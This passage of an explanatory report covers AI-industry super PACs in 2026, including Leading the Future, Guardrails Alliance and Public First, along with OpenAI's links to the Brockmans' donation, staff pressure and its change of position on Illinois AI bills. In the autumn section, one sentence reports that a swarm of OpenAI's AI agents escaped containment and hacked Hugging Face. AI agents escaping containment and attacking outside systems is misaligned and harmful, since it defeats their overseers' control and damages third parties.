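Vlasto responds that the network supports people in both parties who are willing to put "the politics and extremes aside." He and Moffatt have also said that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery" while the country competes for leadership in AI. The network did back Democrats who favor regulation, which counts against the broadest version of the charge, but the charge does fit the campaign against Bores.

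### Influencers, anonymous accounts and new companies

Build American AI has also tried to shape opinion while hiding its involvement. In May 2026, Wired revealed that the group had paid TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a national security threat, according to doc.surf's *Leading the Future*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The influencers worked from scripts, and the aim, according to internal documents, was to "subtly shift public debate." The agency in charge said it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which credits the journalist Taylor Lorenz with the discovery.

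In early June, Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, exposed several anonymous accounts on X that posed as independent users. Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind them. The admission does not establish whether anyone at Build American AI ordered the accounts or knew about them. Days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement criticizing this kind of fake grassroots campaigning.

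Both episodes are more troubling than partisan advertising. A super PAC's television ad has to name its sponsor, so viewers can discount it, but readers of a post by an apparently ordinary user have no reason to suspect a sponsor.

The network's super PACs also face a complaint about transparency. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. When a committee pays a company that then pays others, the committee's filing may name only the first company. A watchdog alleged that the practice breaks the FEC's disclosure rules, but this is not a finding by the FEC. The network did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

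Citation Needed argues that passing money through several committees obscures its original source. This is only partly right for the super PACs. Anyone can trace the transfers back to the lead committee and find Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans within minutes, although a voter who sees "Think Big" at the end of an ad is unlikely to try. Build American AI, by contrast, has no public list of donors.

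Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told Transformer that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions on candidates, policy and operations.

### Endorsing the laws it had opposed

In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI campaigned for Congress to override state AI laws. But by June 2026, Build American AI had supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, despite reservations about audits, and Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future's affiliate had earlier spent millions against the RAISE Act's co-author.

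Transformer linked the change to OpenAI, which had recently endorsed SB 315 and suggested that the Illinois, New York and California laws could set the standard for a federal one. Andreessen Horowitz was still warning about a patchwork of state laws, and another group it funds, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's two main sources of money were therefore associated with different policies. The timing fits Transformer's explanation but does not show that OpenAI asked for the change.

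The endorsements are less of a reversal than they look. A group that mainly fears conflicting rules can consistently accept several states adopting nearly the same ones, especially if Congress might later copy them. The network also gave up very little by endorsing the laws, because its support came too late to affect whether either one passed. New York had enacted the RAISE Act before January 2026, and Build American AI backed SB 315 only after the Illinois legislature had passed it.

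The network's spending shifted too. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, see this as far from the group's original mission and argue that public alarm over AI incidents had made its earlier position, preemption without an equivalent federal standard, "untenable." But Moran's seat was probably safe, and a super PAC that backs likely winners may care more about access to them than about any one bill they have sponsored.

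### No new donations after the summer

Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its affiliates. Hunt told Axios that the money would let the super PAC "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." The lead committee reported no new donations from July to September.

Fundraising seems to have stalled earlier. The committee had received $75.1 million by the end of March, and Citation Needed's page still showed that total in December. The last large contribution on record was Andreessen Horowitz's on February 11. Some donors had also become less enthusiastic about the project. Hashim and Irwin report that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving to it.

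Citation Needed's total for the whole network rose by $5 million between July and December, to $80.8 million. The increase appears under Think Big, but none of the donors listed on the page accounts for it. Leading the Future had twice sent Think Big exactly $5 million, so Citation Needed may have counted an internal transfer as new money.

According to Stan, the network still had just over $20 million after the election, more than half of what it had spent on independent expenditures during the campaign. Hashim and Irwin expected its remaining donors to regroup around a more partisan plan for 2028.

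Building the Future had raised nothing by September 30, yet by December 1 it had spent $2.51 million on one candidate, the South Carolina Republican Darline Graham, according to Transformer. The money most likely came from Leading the Future, which had enough cash to cover the spending, though a new donor may have paid or Building the Future may have bought the advertising on credit.

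## Guardrails Alliance: founders, funders and aims

Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance on June 18, 2026, a week before New York's congressional primaries, with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents. The group began by buying ads for Alex Bores, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026).

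Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix are both progressive organizers, as the news site Blavity notes, whereas Leading the Future is run by one operative from each party. Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix linked AI regulation to opposing the president from the start. Thomas told the New York Times that "people still do have the power to stop this autocratic takeover," which she blamed on both the Trump administration and the tech sector.

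Tech workers had already spent much of the year organizing against contracts with the immigration agency ICE and over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Next Web saw Guardrails Alliance as an attempt to turn that discontent into votes. The founders therefore had a base of potential supporters before they formed the committee, though few of those workers had begun organizing over the details of AI law.

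### The rules it supports

Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* lists three aims: exposing the donors and politicians behind deregulation, supporting candidates at every level who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules," and building a coalition of workers, parents and advocates. The group adds that it is not against technology and believes AI can do people good. The wording may not be final, because it comes from a version of the group's website on Vercel, a hosting service that developers often use to preview unfinished sites.

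On the page, the group does not define "meaningful," name a bill or say whether AI developers should need a license, submit to outside audits or pay for the harm their products cause. Under headings about jobs, children and local communities, it mostly cites opinion polls. For example, it reports that eight in ten parents want more guardrails, but does not specify which guardrails. It celebrates local opposition that blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects in a year, but does not call for a national halt to construction.

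Guardrails Action, a related organization, is probably the super PAC's non-profit arm, given their shared name and the close timing of their October announcements. It is listed as a signer of a letter to congressional leaders in a copy posted by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads. The advocacy group Demand Progress, which organized the letter, says more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the Obernolte-Trahan bill that would override state AI laws.

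Opposing the bill meant giving up the federal audits of leading developers that the June draft offered in return for suspending state laws. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophic accidents at those companies might accept that exchange, since the state laws on frontier models rely largely on disclosure. The exchange looks much worse to a parent or union member, who could lose state protections covering chatbots or hiring software and get little from the audits.

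Guardrails Alliance wants to build a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers, and progressives with a long record of fighting corporate power. The two OpenAI employees named in the super PAC's July filing, Cerón Uribe and Gabriel Wu, have both worked on AI safety. Their donations also support campaigns about jobs and data centers, which have little to do with whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend.

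Based on current evidence, Guardrails Alliance supports disclosure requirements like those in Bores's RAISE Act and wants states to keep the power to pass such laws. Otherwise, its public statements are about as vague as Leading the Future's promise of a "strong and smart" national framework. The clearest policy difference between the two groups is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws.

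### The gap between $5 million and $741,777.63

At launch, Guardrails Alliance had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million during the election cycle, according to a New York Times report cited by The Next Web. When the quarter ended twelve days later, the super PAC's receipts totaled $741,777.63, about 15% of the announced $5 million.

The other $4.26 million cannot have been in the super PAC's accounts, because its July report had to include everything it had received by June 30. Androguider's *Tech Workers Unite* (2026), a blog post that also relays the Times report, describes the $5 million as including money for an associated non-profit. That explains part of the difference, and the rest was probably pledges that donors had not yet paid.

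The non-profit cannot make election campaigning its main activity. If it received most of the $5 million, the budget for ads about candidates was much smaller than the launch coverage suggested.

The advertising that the super PAC announced in October implies that it raised more than $1.5 million in total, a tenth of its $15 million goal. It may well have raised more, because the group later opposed two other candidates. This estimate excludes the income of the group's non-profit.

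### Unions, tech workers and other donors

In *The AI Factions* (2026), Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the groups spending money on AI politics into factions. Using FEC data, Gage names three sources of money for Guardrails Alliance: employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

The two OpenAI employees listed in the July filing gave $205,000 of Guardrails Alliance's receipts. Their gifts attracted most of the attention that month, but other donors, including the unions, gave the remaining $536,777.63, or 72%.

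The unions have a clear interest in AI because it may change the work of teachers and professors, who see students using it every day. One decision by a union's leaders can bring in more money than thousands of members would give individually.

Gage also says that Democratic Party donors fund the wider faction, which she calls the AI Populists. That faction includes another super PAC, Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Some of the Democratic donors may have funded only Tomorrow Together.

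### Is it a grassroots group?

Guardrails Alliance's early receipts do not fit well with how it presented itself at launch, as a populist movement funded by small donations from people "in the trenches of the AI boom." The quoted phrase comes from a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI*.

Cerón Uribe's $200,000 made up 27% of the donations. Gabriel Wu gave $5,000, well above the $200 level beyond which a committee must name its donors.

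If the remaining $536,777.63 had come entirely from small donors giving no more than $200 each, there would have been at least 2,684 of them. A national campaign with heavy press coverage might attract that many, even in its first two weeks, but the actual number was probably much lower because two unions were among the funders. The $15 million goal was even more ambitious, equal to 300,000 donations of $50.

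Leading the Future has a narrower funding base. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied 99% of the money that its super PACs reported from named donors, so Guardrails Alliance would have the broader base even without a mass membership.

"This is not about matching them dollar for dollar," Thomas told the Times. She described the group as a "political home" for people who fear that AI companies opposed to regulation are trying to buy elections. The group says on its website that the coalition's voices "carry further than any billionaire's checkbook."

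This claim has some merit, since a group can organize thousands of people who never give it money, and Curi credits Guardrails Alliance with an instrumental part in rallying tech workers. But organizing many people is different from relying on small donations, and anyone can check the donations. Professional organizers founded the group, and large gifts paid for much of its first campaign. "Populist" fits its message and the people it hopes to represent, but "grassroots" is a generous description of who paid for its ads.

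The Next Web also warned at the time of the launch against treating the New York primary as a contest between people and money. Anthropic's money also supported Bores, as did a separate committee that had taken $3.5 million from a cryptocurrency billionaire.

### Making AI money a liability

"Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," the group told TechCrunch after the November election, in a statement quoted by Gage. This strategy can work without the group outspending Leading the Future. Gage calls the approach, which Tomorrow Together shares, the "punish lane."

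Suppose Leading the Future spends $500,000 on ads praising a House candidate, and Guardrails Alliance responds with ads telling voters that AI investors are paying for the candidate's support. If the second set of ads loses as many votes as the first set won, the candidate gains nothing from the industry's help. Other candidates may notice and publicly ask the industry to stay away, at no cost to Guardrails Alliance. Leading the Future had tried the same kind of deterrence from the other side, by making an example of Bores.

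Candidates do not choose their outside supporters and may learn of a super PAC's help only when the ads appear. The most they can do then is disown the ads and ask the group to stop. Punishing candidates for help they never requested seems unfair unless they have some way to avoid it.

In a letter on October 7, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Seven minutes after Gold's story appeared, Axios reported that Guardrails Alliance would spend $1.2 million on digital and streaming television ads. The timing suggests that the two organizations planned the threat and the spending together.

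The ads opposed Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, all of whom had Leading the Future's support. Including Gomez made the threat more credible to other Democrats, who might otherwise have assumed that a group run by Democratic operatives would not target them. Opposing him was also fairly safe, because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist, so his defeat would not have given the seat to a Republican. According to Gage, the group eventually targeted four Republicans and Gomez in the general election.

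The group also attacks the donors by name. *Who's behind it*, another page on the Vercel version of its site, profiles Marc Andreessen, Joe Lonsdale and Greg Brockman in the style of a police file, with subject numbers and a list of "charges." The section appears in the site's menu as "Villains."

The page contains mistakes that hurt the credibility of a group promising to "follow the money." It counts Andreessen's $25 million share of his firm's money twice and calls Brockman OpenAI's former president, though he still held the post. Lonsdale's profile comes before Brockman's, although Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to one of the network's super PACs, 1% of what the Brockmans gave. If the page is a draft, the group may have corrected these points before publishing it.

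Deciding what counts as AI money is harder. An OpenAI engineer gave more than a quarter of the group's early receipts, presumably from his earnings in the industry. The group could reply that employees who ask for rules on their own employer differ from investors who want fewer rules. That is reasonable, but the distinction depends on the donor's aims rather than the source of the money, which a slogan about toxic AI money does not convey. The distinction is also harder to apply to Anthropic, an AI company that pays for campaigns in favor of regulation.

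### How the Public First network differs

Anthropic is the largest known funder of Public First, the other main group of committees supporting AI safeguards. Guardrails Alliance and Public First both backed Bores and oppose Leading the Future, but they differ in size, method and attitude to the two parties.

| | Guardrails Alliance | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Two progressive organizers | Former members of Congress from both parties |
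| Known funders | AI company staff, AFT, AAUP | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Fundraising announced by June 30, 2026 | About $5 million | More than $80 million |
| Main approach in the general election | Opposing Leading the Future's candidates | Supporting candidates who favor safeguards |
| Parties | Mostly opposes Republicans | Supports candidates of both |

Public First Action, the network's non-profit, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That was more than Guardrails Alliance hoped to raise in the whole election cycle. The non-profit's organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending on races like Bores's.

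Anthropic's share of the money is uncertain. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists a single $20 million gift from the company, while Gage, writing in November, gives $40 million. Anthropic may have given again in between. Even $40 million would be half of the $80 million the non-profit had announced by June, and the non-profit has not named the donors of the rest.

People at Anthropic also gave to the network's super PACs. Citation Needed lists six, who gave a total of $3.15 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Four of the six each gave at least as much as Cerón Uribe gave to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC combined. Axios reports that some OpenAI employees also contributed to Public First's lead super PAC, so not all staff who wanted to support regulation chose the group that was attacking the company's president.

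The network's reliance on a non-profit has drawn criticism from people who share its aims. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls it ironic that a group demanding openness from AI companies was passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. The sums soon grew, and in the second quarter of 2026 alone, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's committee for Democrats, according to Axios.

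Guardrails Alliance is open to a milder version of the same complaint. Its super PAC names its donors, but its associated non-profit, which may have received a large part of the launch money, does not have to. The group's first stated aim is to publish other people's donor networks, and it could answer the complaint by publishing its own in full.

According to Citation Needed, critics also suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. A company that already spends heavily on safety might gain if the law made its competitors do the same. Opponents can easily cite this motive against the rules, even though it would not make the rules bad. Guardrails Alliance avoids the problem as long as its money comes from unions and individuals, who have no competing AI product to sell.

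Public First has mostly supported candidates, while Guardrails Alliance's first general-election ads were all attacks. About 95% of the $23.3 million that Citation Needed records for Public First went to supporting candidates ($15.6 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans). It spent $838,300 opposing candidates, mostly Daniel Franzese, a Florida Republican running for the same House seat as Scott Singer, a Republican the network supported.

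Public First has also tried to persuade conservatives directly, announcing a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A poll cited on the Guardrails Alliance website offers some evidence that such an effort could work, as 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. The Alliance's founders have nonetheless chosen a message about an "autocratic takeover" that few Republican politicians could endorse.

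Each approach suits a different task. Even if Democrats controlled both chambers, a new federal safety law would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, so Public First has good reason to court both parties. Blocking a preemption bill takes only one chamber, and a Democratic majority could do it alone if its members voted together. But the June draft had a Democratic co-author, so Guardrails Alliance has a practical reason to threaten Democrats as well as Republicans.

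## OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future and the pressure from its staff

Guardrails Alliance treats Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million as AI industry money, while OpenAI says it was the couple's own. Federal filings support OpenAI's account of who paid, listing the Brockmans and no contributions from the company. The filings do not show how much OpenAI's executives helped create Leading the Future, or whether politicians regard money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the company's.

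### Chris Lehane's role at the start

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and top lobbyist, is a former Democratic strategist. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, that Lehane effectively created the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake while at the exchange Coinbase. Lehane still sits on Coinbase's board. Josh Vlasto, who now co-leads Leading the Future, was Fairshake's main spokesman.

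The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane and Brockman took part in early conversations in 2025 with Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz about shaping "industry-friendly policies." An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but has no current involvement. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and had given the group no feedback since its launch.

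Others believe Lehane did much more. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles think he picked Vlasto to run the group, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. The Tech Oversight Project calls the group Lehane's "brainchild." Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote online that, as he understood it, Lehane could still shut down the group in its current form. Page invited corrections, and Obsolete notes that nobody offered one.

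A press office may decline to answer a question for many reasons, so its silence is weak evidence. But the part OpenAI confirms matters on its own, because it means the company's top lobbyist, while working there, advised on setting up a political group that campaigns on AI law, the same subject he lobbies on.

In its June 1 statement, OpenAI wrote that employees may donate to political organizations or advise them in a personal capacity. That would cover both Brockman's money and Lehane's advice, but "personal capacity" fits Lehane poorly because advising on AI politics is his job. The company left his role out of the statement, and Transformer criticized the omission.

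### Nathan Leamer's text messages

Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the network's non-profit. On May 3, 2026, he texted Transformer that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." When Transformer later asked how he, Lehane and the group's two leaders divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Zac Moffatt and Vlasto.

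This is the most direct evidence against OpenAI's account, because it comes from someone inside the network. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company has ever funded any part of the network, and OpenAI's spokesperson added that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI. No public filing can settle the question.

Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leading the Future gave Build American AI at least $500,000 in 2025, so some of the Brockmans' $25 million could have reached the non-profit through the super PAC. OpenAI's denial would then be accurate, because the couple gave nothing to Build American AI directly. Leamer would also have been roughly right about where his money came from. This explanation is more likely than a secret corporate gift, which would mean OpenAI had repeatedly misled the press while preparing to sell shares to the public.

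Leamer's belief that the funders had a say is harder to explain. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, maintains that Moffatt and Vlasto make every decision themselves. Both men could be right, since managers waiting for a second $25 million have good reason to listen to the person who promised it, even if they make the final choice.

OpenAI also wrote on June 1 that it does not "have visibility into" Leading the Future's operations. If Brockman, OpenAI's president, did have a say, the claim would be true only if OpenAI does not count what he learned as a donor as company knowledge.

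### What "personal capacity" means when the donor is the president

Legally, a donation is personal when donors use their own money and their employer does not reimburse them. Nothing public suggests that Brockman's gift fails this test. But a legally personal gift can still serve the company's interests, and politicians may read it as a message from the company.

Brockman told Wired in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, according to Obsolete. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the largest donor on the other side, also gave a work-related reason for his $200,000 donation to Guardrails Alliance, saying his safety research might go to waste without regulation. A work-related motive is therefore not enough to make a donation OpenAI's, since that would make Cerón Uribe's donation OpenAI's too.

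Brockman has more authority at OpenAI than Cerón Uribe. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*, cites a report in The Verge that Brockman was running the company's day-to-day operations by August, although Sam Altman remained chief executive. A member of Congress can reasonably infer from Brockman's donations what at least one of the people in charge wants, but can infer almost nothing from Cerón Uribe's about what OpenAI will do.

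Congressional offices appear to have drawn this conclusion. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that aides there routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe Leading the Future's position. This is one person's impression, but Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, seems to have noticed the same confusion. Jain welcomed the June 1 statement partly because OpenAI's staff could now show it to congressional aides.

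Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, has argued that the phrase lets a company "have it both ways," disowning an executive's donation when it causes trouble and taking credit for it when that is useful. By the spring of 2026, the gift was causing OpenAI considerable trouble in Washington and among its own staff.

The best evidence for OpenAI's side is its disagreement with the super PAC. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team hold "entirely opposite views on certain issues." OpenAI said in April that it had worked with New York lawmakers on the state's safety law, while the super PAC was spending millions against Alex Bores, a co-author of that law. Andreessen Horowitz also gave the super PAC twice as much as the Brockmans did, and the super PAC's positions often resembled the firm's.

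Lovely argues in Obsolete that OpenAI's leaders want to stop regulation and use outside groups to keep the dirty work away from the company. This theory is hard to test because it can explain both agreement and disagreement between the company and those groups. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, that two OpenAI executives helped start Leading the Future and one of them paid for a large part of it. Nobody has shown that the company directed it afterwards.

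OpenAI's policy equally protects donors to Guardrails Alliance. When Mission Local asked about them, the company pointed to its June 1 statement, which it had published before the super PAC launched and probably without those donors in mind. OpenAI could not easily object to their donations, because if it had criticized Cerón Uribe for involving the company in politics, it would have had to explain why a far larger gift from its president was acceptable.

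### From a promised payment to the June 1 statement

In February 2026, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the Brockmans would pay their second $25 million in the first quarter. OpenAI employees criticized the couple's donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Stan's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Staff had a second complaint in the spring, when OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for some catastrophes. An employee told Transformer that colleagues had raised both the bill and OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future with the global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane to clarify those ties.

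This account of the meeting comes from one unnamed employee, but it fits what Lehane was telling reporters around the same time. He told WP Intelligence, a Washington Post news service, that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics" of Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project quotes him as saying "That's not OpenAI" about the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement to employees on June 1, the day OpenAI published it. This account comes from *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor based on internal Slack messages.

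In the statement, OpenAI wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It acknowledged that employees' political activity "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes." It added that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement). Jain read the passage as criticism of Leading the Future, though OpenAI did not directly accuse the group of astroturfing.

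Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and added that "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF." Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to LTF, later named Wolfe as a donor.

The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the group. That goes too far for the June 1 statement, which did not discuss the group's creation. But it is fair to criticize the omission, because Lehane's role was one of the main reasons people doubted that OpenAI and the group were separate.

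The statement is also the clearest concession employees won. They had asked for a public clarification and got one within weeks, but it did not commit Brockman to anything.

### The $25 million that never arrived

On June 11, ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time."

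The last three words left him free to give again. He did not announce the decision publicly, and campaign finance reports do not list dropped pledges. Leading the Future's July report showed that the second payment had not come, but not whether it was late or cancelled.

The public learned the news 111 days after OpenAI's employees did, when The New York Times obtained the message and reported on it on September 30. In July, press coverage of the staff donations still described a $50 million pledge of which the Brockmans had paid half.

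If Cerón Uribe gave to Guardrails Alliance after it launched on June 18, his donation came at least a week after Brockman's message to staff. Unless he had missed or doubted the message, he was probably trying to counter the money Leading the Future already had, including the Brockmans' first $25 million.

### Did employees make Brockman stop?

Guardrails Alliance credits the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though the group had an interest in claiming a victory over its main opponent. The employees' July donations could not have been an important part of that pressure. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more, and he did so a week before Guardrails Alliance launched and more than a month before Wired reported the gifts. Stan's article mentions the group's claim right after the donations, so a reader could easily connect the two.

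Complaints from employees are a more plausible cause. Brockman wrote to them directly within weeks of the confrontation with Lehane, and in the same message he apologized for the distraction and told them about the money. Lovely argues in Obsolete that because AI researchers are scarce, they have considerable power over their employers. A company preparing for a public offering would not want to lose researchers over its president's political donations.

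But the payment was already late when staff met Lehane. Leading the Future had expected it by March 31, and Brockman did not tell employees of his decision until 72 days later. Earlier staff complaints may have made him hesitate, or he may have delayed for unrelated reasons.

He also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to the Wall Street Journal. He was most likely referring to the campaign against Bores, because it was the network's most expensive and most criticized attack.

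Bad publicity was also building over Build American AI's paid influencers in May and the anonymous X accounts in early June. Obsolete describes one of the accounts, "John Doomer," as posing as an extreme opponent of AI. The account had posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Altman's property. OpenAI's president could reasonably have wanted to cut ties with the network for these reasons, regardless of what his employees thought.

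These causes are hard to separate because the same news stories that embarrassed Brockman also upset his staff. According to Lovely's headline, employees forced him to back down. Showing that would require evidence that he still intended to pay until they objected, and the missed deadline in March is evidence against that. His own words make it likely that employees contributed to the decision.

Whatever the cause, the effect on Leading the Future was limited. A second payment would have added a third to what its lead committee had raised by the end of March, but the committee still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June. Employees who wanted Brockman to stop giving got that outcome, but it did little for those who wanted to weaken the group.

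### OpenAI changes sides in Illinois

OpenAI's position on state law changed during the same months. In April 2026 it was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill under which developers of advanced AI would not be liable if their systems caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that this protection would apply even if the AI had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

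A developer would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce this. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically depends only on the harm, not on the company's state of mind. Under SB 3444, victims would have had to prove intent or recklessness, which is very hard to do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible."

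An OpenAI spokesperson defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a stronger reason to prevent one, although the threat of unlimited claims might also lead it to hold back useful products. The bill would have removed much of that incentive to prevent disasters in exchange for a document that nobody would enforce.

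Within weeks OpenAI had dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the new law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an annual independent audit. In an article for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI praised the audits in particular and said it had discussed SB 315 with lawmakers while it was being developed.

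Transformer notes that the switch came in the weeks after employees had expressed disappointment about SB 3444. The timing suggests that their disappointment may have played a part, but OpenAI had other reasons to switch. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card," and was supporting a different Illinois bill that would make developers liable for some harms to children. OpenAI was therefore hurting its reputation by supporting a bill that would probably fail.

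OpenAI was also turning to the states because Congress was deadlocked. Lehane told Politico that the company wanted several large states to pass matching laws and so "de facto create a national standard," a plan he calls "reverse federalism." California and New York had already passed theirs, and Illinois was next. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Munis in April that the company hoped state laws would inform a national framework, so the broad strategy predates the May meeting.

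Staff pressure better explains why OpenAI stopped supporting SB 3444 than why it took a wider interest in state laws. Even with SB 3444, the pressure may only have led the company to drop its support sooner than it otherwise would have.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the three states' laws as progress toward a common baseline. He published it on July 15, the day Wired reported the staff donations. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more safety bills in California, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (2026).

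Forkast argues that this strategy favors established companies, which can afford to comply. The argument is partly persuasive for state laws that cover smaller developers. But Forkast also reports that OpenAI wants national rules to exempt startups and open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to use. Many of OpenAI's competitors would then not have to comply with those rules.

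The company's new position put it at odds with the super PAC its president had funded. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's work in state capitals with Leading the Future's campaign for Congress to override state laws. Both eventually want a national standard, but for OpenAI strong state laws are a way to get there, and preemption would eliminate them.

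### Brockman's position in the autumn

By October, OpenAI's executives were calling more loudly for federal safety rules. The company had disclosed over the summer that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brockman and five other technology executives later signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement. Rozen reports that they agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their systems from hacking others.

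Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development," and some of the candidates it backs are skeptical of regulation. Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, had said he supported blocking states from regulating AI. Two other Republicans it backed, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, said on their campaign websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" rules.

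Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is." Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donations. Brockman wrote on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation." Hunt says the group wants candidates who will pass a strong national framework.

Brockman's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can accept outside auditors voluntarily while its president funds candidates who oppose mandatory audits. But a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and they can withdraw, so the staff who gave to Guardrails Alliance might find it inadequate. Cerón Uribe had asked for rules that would hold companies accountable.

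Brockman could also point out that he had stopped giving. By the end of October, reporters were describing Leading the Future as in decline. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) recalled its reputation as a "death star" for candidates who wanted to regulate AI and suggested that it was "flickering out." But its network reported $34 million in hand that month, according to Bot Mutiny.

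Moffatt and Vlasto still controlled the money Brockman had already given. In June, around the time he wrote to his staff that he had no plans to give more, the network had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertising and had tens of millions left. It kept campaigning for months afterward, and Bot Mutiny reports that it had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26.

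## What donations by AI company staff say about opinion inside the companies

OpenAI's president and the employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance funded opposite sides of the dispute over AI rules, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his staff funded the same side. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), published in Mission Local, compares the two companies and, more briefly, covers Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

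### Giving at three companies

The table shows Mission Local's count of gifts in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. It leaves out Amodei's $1 million to Public First and the Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future.

| Company | Recipient | Staff donors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Guardrails Alliance | 2 | $205,000 |
| OpenAI | Dream NYC | 1 | $200,000 |
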